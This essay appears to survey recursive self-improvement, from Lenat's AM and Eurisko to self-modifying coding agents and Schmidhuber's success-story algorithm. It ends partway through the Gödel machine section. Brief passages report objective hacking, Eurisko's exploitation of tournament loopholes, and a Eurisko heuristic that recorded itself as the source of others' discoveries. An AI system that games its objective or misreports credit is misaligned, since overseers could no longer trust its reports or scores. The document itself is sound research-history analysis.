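# Recursive self-improvement on little compute: the record from Eurisko to self-modifying coding agents

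## What recursive self-improvement means and how to test whether gains compound

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the part of itself that produces improvements, then uses the improved part for the next round. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for taking it seriously in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

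The argument leaves open how hard it is to find each next design. Progress keeps accelerating if every improvement makes the next one easier, but slows down if the easy improvements are found first. Researchers can measure this on a small scale. Since the 1970s they have built programs that try to improve themselves, often on modest hardware. Some rewrite their own rules of thumb, others search for learning algorithms, and recent coding agents edit their own source code.

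Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" in a more ambitious sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds "We are not there yet". The loop can also include people, AI agents, automatic graders and computers working together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A program that edits its own code is just the easiest case to experiment on.

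### Improving the work, and improving the improver

Consider an agent that fixes software bugs. The part that proposes and makes changes to this agent is the improver. If the agent gets better at fixing bugs but the improver stays the same, the improvement is first-order, no matter how many rounds the process runs.

*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), represents one round of improvement as X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)], where X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback (test results, say) and I is the improver. The process becomes recursive when I also changes and the changed I makes the next change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the same criterion, that a change the system keeps must alter how it produces the next improvement.

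In practice the distinction is unclear. Liu and colleagues count the rules for evaluating and selecting changes as part of the improver, but many systems leave those rules fixed. For example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent could rewrite its tools and its way of working, but not the procedure that picks which version to modify next.

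Self-modifying coding agents both fix other people's code and edit their own. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a higher score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent is better at improving itself, and they call this a key assumption. It's a reasonable guess, since editing an agent is a coding task. But Liu and colleagues report that another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, produced agents whose current scores poorly predicted how good their descendants would be. So a rising task score isn't enough by itself to show that agents are getting better at improving themselves.

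### Base models, scaffolds and benchmarks

Most recent systems call a language model that somebody else trained, known as the base model, and in most experiments the agent cannot change it. A base model alone only generates text, so to fix a bug it needs a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), which is the code, prompts and tools that let it open files, run commands, look at the results and try again. The base model and scaffold together make up the agent. When a coding agent from 2025 or 2026 "rewrites itself", it is nearly always rewriting the scaffold.

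A better scaffold can raise a model's benchmark score substantially without any recursion. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 62.3% to 70.2% on one benchmark with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% when it moved from one published scaffold to another. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started their agent with a bare scaffold of two tools, and an agent that starts so low can gain a good deal by rediscovering what human engineers already do routinely.

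A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Held-out tasks are test problems that were not used to choose which changes to keep. Two benchmarks are common in this field.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees: tests that failed before and should now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass. The benchmark is called "Verified" because 93 software developers screened the problems, with three checking each one, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.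 Brand and Denain cite the screeners' estimates that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the problems come from the web framework Django.

Polyglot is a set of 225 programming exercises. To build it, the open-source coding-assistant project Aider (2024) tested seven models on 697 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept those that at most three of the models solved. The first scores ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o mini to 61.7% for OpenAI's o1. Under the standard rule, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails gets the test results and a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed no test results, so their Polyglot scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

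Both benchmarks are narrow, and SWE-bench Verified has become less reliable. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after its engineers audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every leading model they probed could also reproduce some of the problem texts or human fixes, which means that it had seen them in training. Code can also pass the tests without being acceptable to a project's maintainers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automatic grader, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

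In self-improvement experiments, memorised fixes make an agent's absolute scores suspect, but they have less effect on the difference between the old and new versions' scores, because both versions normally call the same base model. A new scaffold might still score higher simply because it is better at getting the model to recall those fixes.

A worse problem is objective hacking (also called reward hacking), where a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A coding score also doesn't measure safeguards, the checks, limits, logs and instructions that people put in or around a system to keep its behaviour acceptable. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations.

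### Three curves that are hard to tell apart

Gains compound when each round's gain increases the next round's gain, with the same resources used in every round. Suppose a system starts with a score of 100 on an open-ended scale and runs for ten rounds.

A system starts with a score of 100 and runs for 10 rounds. If it gains 10 points a round, its score after t rounds is 100 + 10t, and it ends at 200. If it gains 10% of its current score each round, its score is 100 × 1.1^t, and it ends at about 259. If each round halves the distance to a ceiling of 200, its score is 200 − 100 × 0.5^t, which levels off just below 200. Only the 10% gains compound. The last column below shows a slower version of the ceiling case, in which each round closes a tenth of the remaining distance.

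| Round | Gain of 10 | Gain of 10% | Half the distance to 200 | A tenth of the distance to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 150 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 175 | 119 |
| 3 | 130 | 133.1 | 187.5 | 127.1 |
| 5 | 150 | 161.1 | 196.9 | 141.0 |
| 7 | 170 | 194.9 | 199.2 | 152.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 259.4 | 199.9 | 165.1 |

After three rounds, the steady system scores 130, the compounding one 133 and the gently slowing one 127. A little noise in the scores would make the three impossible to tell apart. The system that halves its distance to the ceiling is easier to distinguish, but its scores are misleading because it leads the compounding system through round seven, even though it makes most of its progress in the first two rounds. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says that "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped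 curve that starts out nearly flat, climbs increasingly fast and then levels off. The essay argues that AI progress will lose efficiency to friction in this way. Economists who model growth ask a similar question about research as a whole.

Percentage scores stop at 100, so a curve can flatten when the benchmark runs out of unsolved tasks, even if the system's ability is still growing.

### Five tests

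Five tests apply to every system from Eurisko in the 1970s to the coding agents of 2026: a frozen-improver baseline, equal total resources, held-out tasks, repeated runs, and enough rounds to see how the gains change from one round to the next.

A frozen-improver baseline is a control run in which the original improver makes every change. If a self-rewriting run does no better than this baseline, rewriting the improver added nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments include such a baseline, in which the starting agent does all the editing and its descendants only solve tasks. Liu and colleagues describe two comparisons of this kind from automated AI research. With MetaRSI-v1, researchers started both arms from the same system with matched budgets, and the run with the updated improver gained 7.2 points, against 4.9 without the update. With AIDE², researchers compared a research agent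 that the system had discovered with the original improver, in three runs of 50 steps each, and the two effectively tied at about 0.780 and 0.782.

The MetaRSI-v1 result also shows that a better improver is not enough to make gains compound. Over five rounds, the updated arm gained 26.2 points and the other arm gained 20.7, but the gain per round shrank in both.

Three papers refine this control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, separates freezing the improver from freezing only the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, to show which of them helped. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires the revised process to make a positive gain as well as beat the old one, since otherwise an improver could win by doing less damage. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with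 less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources, and doesn't count reaching the old level with less work.

Equal total resources means that each compared system gets the same hardware, model calls and experiment budget, including what it uses for search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to itself included making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best, which raises the score partly by using more model calls on each task. The MetaRSI-v1 comparison is open to a similar complaint because the resources used to update the improver were counted separately.

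*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting an agent's scaffold can do worse than retrying tasks on the same budget. Each method had five rounds or attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One method rewrote the scaffold between rounds, while another left it alone and tried each task five times. Averaged over three models, the starting agent solved 67.6% of tasks, the rewritten scaffold 69.7% and the repeated attempts 82.0%. This comparison somewhat favors repetition, because the tasks' own tests picked out the correct attempt. But rewriting still reached only 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts with the rewritten scaffolds succeeded. With no tests available to either method, repetition scored 72.3% and rewriting 67.4%.

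The same rewriting method did not raise the average score on held-out tasks, which was 63.2% both before and after. Wang and colleagues ran the method on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. They did find large gains on long, unfamiliar games, where the agent rewrote its scaffold separately for each game. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses a similar split on SWE-bench Verified, with 50 tasks for the search and 450 for the test.

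A harsher check is to test the agents on a different benchmark. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin and Huxley machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Scores on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7% and 88.3%, respectively. The same agents' scores barely changed on other benchmarks, going from 64.0% to 63.3% and 65.3% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 64.0% to 62.7% and 64.7% on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that gains did transfer. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent. Gains on one benchmark may or may not carry over to another, so each system needs its own held-out test.

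Repeated runs matter because the results of these searches depend heavily on luck, and small test sets add more noise. In a 60-task test, each task counts for 1.7 percentage points, and near a 50% solve rate sampling alone gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. Repeating only the final evaluation isn't enough, because the search itself might have been lucky. Ren and colleagues treat a whole run, from starting agent to final agent, as the unit to repeat. In three runs, the Huxley machine's final agents scored 68%, 62% and 66% on their SWE-bench Verified sample. Repeating whole runs can be slow, though, as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

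The number of rounds also matters. Ren and colleagues followed one ten-round run of their own system, ELITE, which chooses changes without looking at benchmark scores. The first change it accepted raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted changes, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%. About four-fifths of the gain came in one step, which resembles the halving curve far more than the compounding one. A single run on a scale that stops at 100 can't rule much out, but a report that ended after the first accepted change would have shown the large jump without the slowdown that followed.

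### What "low compute" covers

Low compute means that a university group or a small company could pay for the machines, model calls and experiments needed to run the improvement loop. Ren and colleagues put the model fees for a full run at $8 to $125, depending on the method and the base model, and the time at 5 to 48 hours. Fixed compute is a separate condition that an experiment can meet or fail at any price. It requires that the compute budget does not grow from one round to the next or differ between the systems compared.

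The running cost accounts for most of the expense of the older programs, but for agents built on language models it omits the largest part, which is training the base model. A search that costs $45 may call a model that cost millions to train, so the $45 is only a marginal cost. How much of the result to credit to that earlier training is a separate question. The self-improvement loop usually can't change the base model either. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain theirs because of the computation required, and they say the frozen model's abilities limit how far their agent can improve.

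## AM and Eurisko: heuristics that rewrite heuristics, 1976–1984

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning Eurisko, a program that would get better at making discoveries by improving its own rules of thumb. He wanted it because his previous program, AM, had run out of discoveries to make. Eurisko's knowledge came from what people typed in and from its own experiments, rather than from a pretrained model. The experiments ran on early single-user computers.

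### AM and its short definitions

Lenat built AM for his doctorate at Stanford and described it in *AM* (1976). The program explored elementary mathematics by defining new concepts, looking for examples of them and guessing at patterns, but it could not prove anything. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), it started with 115 concepts, mostly about finite sets, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest an action when some condition holds.

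One of AM's heuristics added "generalise this concept" to its list of tasks if AM found very few examples of a concept. When AM compared random pairs of objects to find equal sets, hardly any pairs matched, so it loosened the definition of equality in several ways. One of the looser versions meant "has the same length as", which led AM to the natural numbers.

AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, with reasons for each, and worked on the highest-rated one. In one run it sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three, and it conjectured that every number with three divisors is a perfect square. The person watching the run renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes". AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's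 conjecture.

The order of tasks on AM's agenda mattered. In one experiment, Lenat made AM alternate between the best task and a random one, and it ran at about half its usual speed, roughly what you would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing.

Lenat's thesis chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978) counts about 200 new concepts. He thought 130 of them were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. Many of the rest were useless, such as an operation that checked whether x and y were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into the set z. AM also repeatedly composed the operation "compose" with itself.

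Lenat worked out only later why so many of the concepts had been any good. AM stored each concept's definition as a short program in the language Lisp, which tested whether something was an example of the concept. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), illustrates this with the concept "set of sets". In plain English, its test was:

> s is a set, and every member of s is a set

If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places in a test for sets of sets, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was searching through small Lisp programs, and Lisp expresses common mathematical ideas very briefly. A small change to a short definition therefore had a good chance of producing another useful one.

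This worked less well as AM built new concepts out of its earlier ones. The definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM added concepts but never improved its heuristics, which became less effective as the concepts moved further away from sets. In *Evaluating AM* Lenat wrote that AM stalled less because of limits on computer time and memory than because it lacked rules for making new heuristics. A faster computer would not have helped it much.

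### Heuristics as units that other heuristics can edit

At first Lenat expected this to be easy to fix. AM already had general rules for creating and judging concepts, so in his 1979 article he proposed rewriting each heuristic in the same format as a mathematical concept so that those rules could work on heuristics too. He described this as the only real change between AM and Eurisko.

Eurisko stored everything as units, which are named records with labelled entries called slots. Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its slots list the categories the gun belongs to, the damage it does, and who created the unit and when.

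Two of the slots hold scores between 0 and 1,000, which Eurisko adjusted as it ran. "Worth" is how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them. "MyWorth" is how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found very little.

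Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, each with its own agenda of tasks. The middle loop chose the best task on that agenda, and the inner loop ran the heuristics that might help with it. A heuristic was supposed to take about a minute, while work on a topic could last from minutes to, in rare cases, days. If a task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

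Heuristics were units too, so any heuristic could examine, copy or change any other. The kinds of slot and the three loops were also units, so Eurisko could invent new kinds of slot. It could therefore change almost every part of the process it used to improve itself, at least in principle.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) sets out the process in seven steps. In the first four, which describe AM fairly well, the program gathers data about its new concepts, looks for patterns, forms and tests hypotheses, and makes new definitions that shorten the best hypotheses. After AM, Lenat added a fifth step, in which the program writes new heuristics based on hindsight, and a sixth, in which it changes how it represents its knowledge. The seventh is the claim that a body of heuristics is enough to guide every step, including the fifth and sixth.

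### How Eurisko edited heuristic H12

Lenat describes one self-edit in enough detail to follow. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 successfully many times. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with a similar record. Heuristics count as operators, so Eurisko put "generalise H12" on an agenda.

H12 had a slot called If-Potentially-Relevant, which held a quick check of whether H12 might apply, before a slower and stricter check. When Eurisko reached the task, one of the heuristics it ran found that the quick check joined its conditions with AND. It made a new version, H12′, that used OR instead.

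With OR, any one of the conditions was enough, so H12′ passed the quick check much more often than H12. But it was relevant no more often, and its quick check took about as long to run, so the edit only added false alarms.

Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic.
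- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Most rules drawn from a single failure will be wrong or too extreme. Eurisko therefore gave each of these rules only some chance of taking effect, and recorded how well each one did. It permanently kept the first rule and a variant of the second. Both fit well with Lenat's description of heuristics as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982).

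This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, since Eurisko changed the rules it would later use to edit heuristics. The gain looks small, though. The new rules stopped Eurisko from repeating one kind of bad edit, and Lenat doesn't say how much time that saved.

Edits like this also took a lot of effort to test. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge it. A new heuristic therefore has to improve a lot of later work to justify that effort. Some heuristics did harm. One recorded itself as the source of others' discoveries, which led Lenat to put some code out of the program's reach, and another was a rule to delete every machine-made heuristic.

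### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous results came from *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to over a hundred pages. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships with about 50 parameters each, so there were far too many designs to search systematically. The battles needed little skill, because the designs of the two fleets usually decided the winner.

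Lenat entered the American national Traveller tournament, a six-round knockout, in July 1981. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before, and Lenat told the journalist George Johnson three years later that he "never did actually play Traveller by hand."

Lenat says people added 146 units to the program by hand, covering the rules of the game and including three new heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's publishers had built a mathematical model that recommended about twenty giant ships, and most players brought something similar.

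Eurisko changed the designs and ran battles between the fleets, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, any one of which would explain why the winner was better. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between them. The first changes to the fleets were random, but the rules it learned soon limited which changes it tried.

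One general rule was to choose a design that was nearly, but not quite, the most extreme. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, with a limit of 100, and 75 of them were slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 big ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. After the second exchange the enemy had 11 ships and Eurisko had 70, and after the fourth the enemy had one and Eurisko had 46. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

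Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. It also found a tiny ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit, after a lifeboat was the sole survivor of a terrible fleet. The rules let a player withdraw damaged ships for repairs while others kept fighting. With the tiny ship alone at the front, Eurisko's fleet could effectively restart any battle it was losing. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered.

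Lenat accepted that these tricks had little to do with real naval design, and said the goal was to win the tournament. Eurisko met that goal, but the same designs would have been objective hacking if the goal had been to learn about naval warfare.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held, including the one about nearly extreme designs. Eurisko's new fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. This is better evidence of self-improvement than the first win, because rules learned in one competition carried over to another. But Lenat gives no separate running time for 1982. He also did not compare this run with one that started without the old heuristics, so there is no way to tell how much they helped.

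By the time Lenat wrote up the results, Eurisko had run for 1,300 CPU hours on fleet design, or about 54 days on one machine. He reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded ones he understood and liked. He split the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone. If selecting changes is part of the improver's job, Lenat did a good part of that job himself.

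The tournament's difficulty is also hard to judge. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, so another entrant had partly worked out the same idea.

### Mathematics, Lisp and chip design

Traveller suited Eurisko because few people had explored the game. Lenat had started with mathematics, which was less rewarding. He and two colleagues had condensed most of AM's 243 rules into 50 heuristics, and Eurisko began with these and about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

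One of Eurisko's new heuristics came from the difference between multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding every way to factor a number, which is slow. The rule was that if Eurisko was going to use an inverse function even once, it was usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This is sensible but applies to any kind of calculation. Lenat regretted that Eurisko had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians might have left little to find there, or that he might have organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

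Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time in mathematics trying to create new heuristics and slots. If that proportion held over the 500 hours, each of the 18 successes took about seven hours on average. Lenat doesn't report whether later successes came faster than earlier ones, so it's unclear whether the improvements compounded.

Eurisko also worked on Lisp, the language it was written in. In Lisp, EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same structure and is usually slower. Eurisko conjectured from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Most of the changes to EQ introduced bugs, and most of the changes to EQUAL were useless, but a few changes improved the code.

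In one of these experiments, Eurisko tried adding an EQ test to the front of EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise this made EQUAL faster. The cause was a small bug in that version of Lisp, and the maintainers fixed it immediately.

Chip design used far more computing than the other domains. Eurisko's search for three-dimensional circuits took about ten times as long as its work on fleets, which implies well over 10,000 CPU hours. It quickly rediscovered familiar devices such as the silicon diode, and Lenat explained that these were short sentences in the language he had given it. Its heuristics about symmetry later led to a simple device that computed NAND and OR simultaneously. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

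The nearest thing to a controlled test was a simulation of evolution in which imaginary animals competed and the winners had mutated offspring. Eurisko learned which mutations went well together, so an animal might get thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reported that evolution made almost no progress with random mutations and quite rapid progress when the heuristics chose them, but he gave no figures in that paper. The comparison shows only that having heuristics was better than having none. It doesn't show whether the heuristics Eurisko had improved were better than the ones it started with, which would take a frozen-improver baseline.

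### Why the gains ran out

Lenat's original plan for Eurisko failed for several years. He had put heuristics into the same format as mathematical concepts and let them edit each other, but "Time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and each slot held a large piece of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. Almost any change to this code broke it, which was the same problem that had stopped AM.

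A rough calculation shows why the length of a piece of code matters so much. Suppose that a change to one line has a 5% chance of clashing with each of the other lines. The change survives with probability 0.95² ≈ 90% in a piece 3 lines long, but 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5% in a piece 60 lines long. The 5% chance of a clash is invented, but similar figures also make a change much less likely to survive in the longer piece.

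Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3 by replacing IF and THEN with dozens of more specialised slots. For example, they saw that many heuristics printed something just before finishing, so they moved those commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. Each slot now held a little code of a predictable kind, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

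People made most of this large improvement to the improver by hand. Eurisko could also create slots, though Lenat says it rarely did. For example, when the unit for a chip design listed hundreds of parts in a single slot, the program replaced that slot with separate ones for gates, wires and so on.

Eurisko also kept needing new kinds of slots, on average one for every seven heuristics it found. Slots that suit ship design won't suit chip design, and as heuristics build on each other, their code gets longer again. Lenat expected that without a steady supply of new slots, the program would start thrashing, or working hard without making progress.

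Lenat represented the three loops of Eurisko's control code as units so that the program could improve them, but he wrote that its changes to them had "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. So Eurisko could improve its heuristics, and occasionally its slots, but not its control code.

### Lenat's changing explanations, and his critics

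Lenat's explanation of his programs' limits changed as the work went on. In the late 1970s he thought AM had stopped because it couldn't create new heuristics. He tested that idea with Eurisko, but being able to edit heuristics helped little while the code in each slot was so long. By 1983 he thought a good representation was even more necessary than new heuristics.

Lenat and John Seely Brown took this further in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), asking "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. Their answer gives a central role to representation and to the relationship between form and content. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) reprints the plans for Eurisko that end an earlier version of the paper. Lenat and Brown were still trying to get the program to extend its set of slots automatically, a step their explanation depends on, so that its representation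 would stay natural as it moved into new areas.

Lenat's next explanation was that the programs knew too little. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) recalled that they had hoped to enter enough knowledge for the system to learn more through language and machine learning from the mid-1990s. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary from September 2023, traces the project to Eurisko's need for human judgement.

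Cyc was also a plan for self-sustaining improvement, but it required a huge amount of human work at the start. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars over 40 years, and finds no evidence that the system became generally intelligent. That counts against Lenat's hope for Cyc, but it doesn't show what would have happened if he had continued with Eurisko.

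Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, praised Lenat for going back to a program's weaknesses at a time when most AI researchers moved on after a few good examples.

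Lenat built Eurisko to deal with AM's failure. But he changed the heuristics, the representation and the subject matter between the two programs, so comparing them can't show which change mattered.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) made the more basic complaint that AI researchers too often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on. They used AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure.

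Lenat agreed with their plea for better reporting and conceded many of the details. AM's 243 published rules, for instance, were closer to 150 pieces of code, some very big. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described it and the complications were in the rules.

The concession matters because AM's power was supposed to come from its rules. *Evaluating AM* had already mentioned that some heuristics were so interwoven in the code that Lenat couldn't easily trace what each one contributed. Without knowing each one's contribution, nobody could check whether a few general rules had produced most of AM's results, or whether special cases hidden in the code had led AM towards results Lenat already knew.

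### Haase's closed cycle and Cyrano

Haase rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko from Lenat's descriptions and made a more precise diagnosis. A discovery program makes new concepts by combining old ones. If it starts with 100 concepts, can combine only those, and has one way of combining two at a time, it can make at most 10,000 combinations. To get further, it must be able to use its new concepts as inputs in the next round, which Haase called closing the cycle of discovery.

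His best example is AM's discovery of numbers, which depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE. It took two tests, a loose one and a strict one, and looked for a function f such that two things pass the loose test exactly when their transformed versions pass the strict one:

> loose(x, y) holds exactly when strict(f(x), f(y)) holds

AM's loose test was "has the same length as" and its strict test was "is an equal list". The function f replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T), and any two lists of the same length became equal. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM went on to arithmetic.

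CANONIZE, the heuristic behind AM's biggest step, never worked again. It could only recognise a fixed handful of changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing their items, and the concept it had produced, lists of identical Ts, had no structure left for it to use. Haase also pointed out that Lenat had supplied much of the meaning by naming the concept "Numbers", since AM represented it only as lists of Ts.

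Haase designed his own program, Cyrano, to avoid this. When it found a relation like "has the same length as", it created a full concept for each group of matching things, such as the class of all five-item lists. Operations carried over to the new concepts. Joining a list of two items to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists automatically became addition. Because the groups were ordinary concepts, Cyrano could in principle group them again, and Haase hoped it would reach modular arithmetic that way.

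Cyrano hadn't got that far in March 1987. It could generate plenty of possible new concepts, but Haase wrote that it was not advanced enough for him to learn from it how to choose between them. His analysis explains well why CANONIZE worked only once, but Cyrano did not show whether a program with a closed cycle would have kept going.

### The recovered source code

For forty years other researchers couldn't check Lenat's account of Eurisko by running the program. He kept the source code to himself, and later said that he had no copy of AM or Eurisko. After he died in 2023, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched the web for file names that Lenat had mentioned in his thesis. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes finding both programs, and files related to Traveller, in an online archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. A password had protected the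 files during Lenat's lifetime.

Another programmer, seveno4, soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system from Lenat's time. Young (2025) describes the project that adapts Medley to modern computers. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to compile and start the program but reports no results. The reruns therefore show that the code is real and still works, but they don't confirm the tournament fleets, the eleven mathematical heuristics or the chip designs.

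The files may also differ from the program Lenat described. He did much of his later work at Xerox in a saved memory image that he had used for years, and that image is probably lost.

Even so, the code makes it possible to compare Eurisko with a frozen-improver baseline, a comparison Lenat never reported. A modern computer should get through 1,300 hours of 1980s computing fairly quickly. The experimenter would have to decide how to handle Lenat's part in the original runs, since each morning he deleted the heuristics he thought were bad.

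## Gödel machines: self-rewriting that requires a proof

Lenat decided by hand which of Eurisko's changes to itself to keep. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, spent two decades designing programs that would make this decision without human help. His 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich extended genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, so that the methods of mutation could evolve too. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he labels the thesis "First concrete RSI" (recursive self-improvement), though Eurisko had edited its own heuristics several years earlier.

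### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes itself first and checks later whether the change helped. In the most self-referential version, the learner has a table of probabilities for which instruction to run next, and one of the instructions changes the table, so the learner can change how often, and where, it changes itself.

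Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities. At occasional checkpoints, the success-story algorithm works out the average reward per time step since each earlier checkpoint that still stands. These averages have to keep rising:

> R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. If the latest average isn't higher than the one before, the algorithm restores the probabilities from before the latest checkpoint and repeats the comparison.

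Suppose a learner changes itself at step 1,000, when it has 100 points, and again at step 2,000, when it has 250. At step 3,000 it has 380. It has averaged 0.127 points per step since the start, 0.14 since the first change and 0.13 since the second. The algorithm keeps the first change and undoes the second.

The clock keeps running during learning, so time spent on learning counts against a change. A change also gets credit for any later changes it made possible, as it should in a test of self-improvement. But each change gets only one trial, so a bad one can be kept because of a lucky run of rewards.

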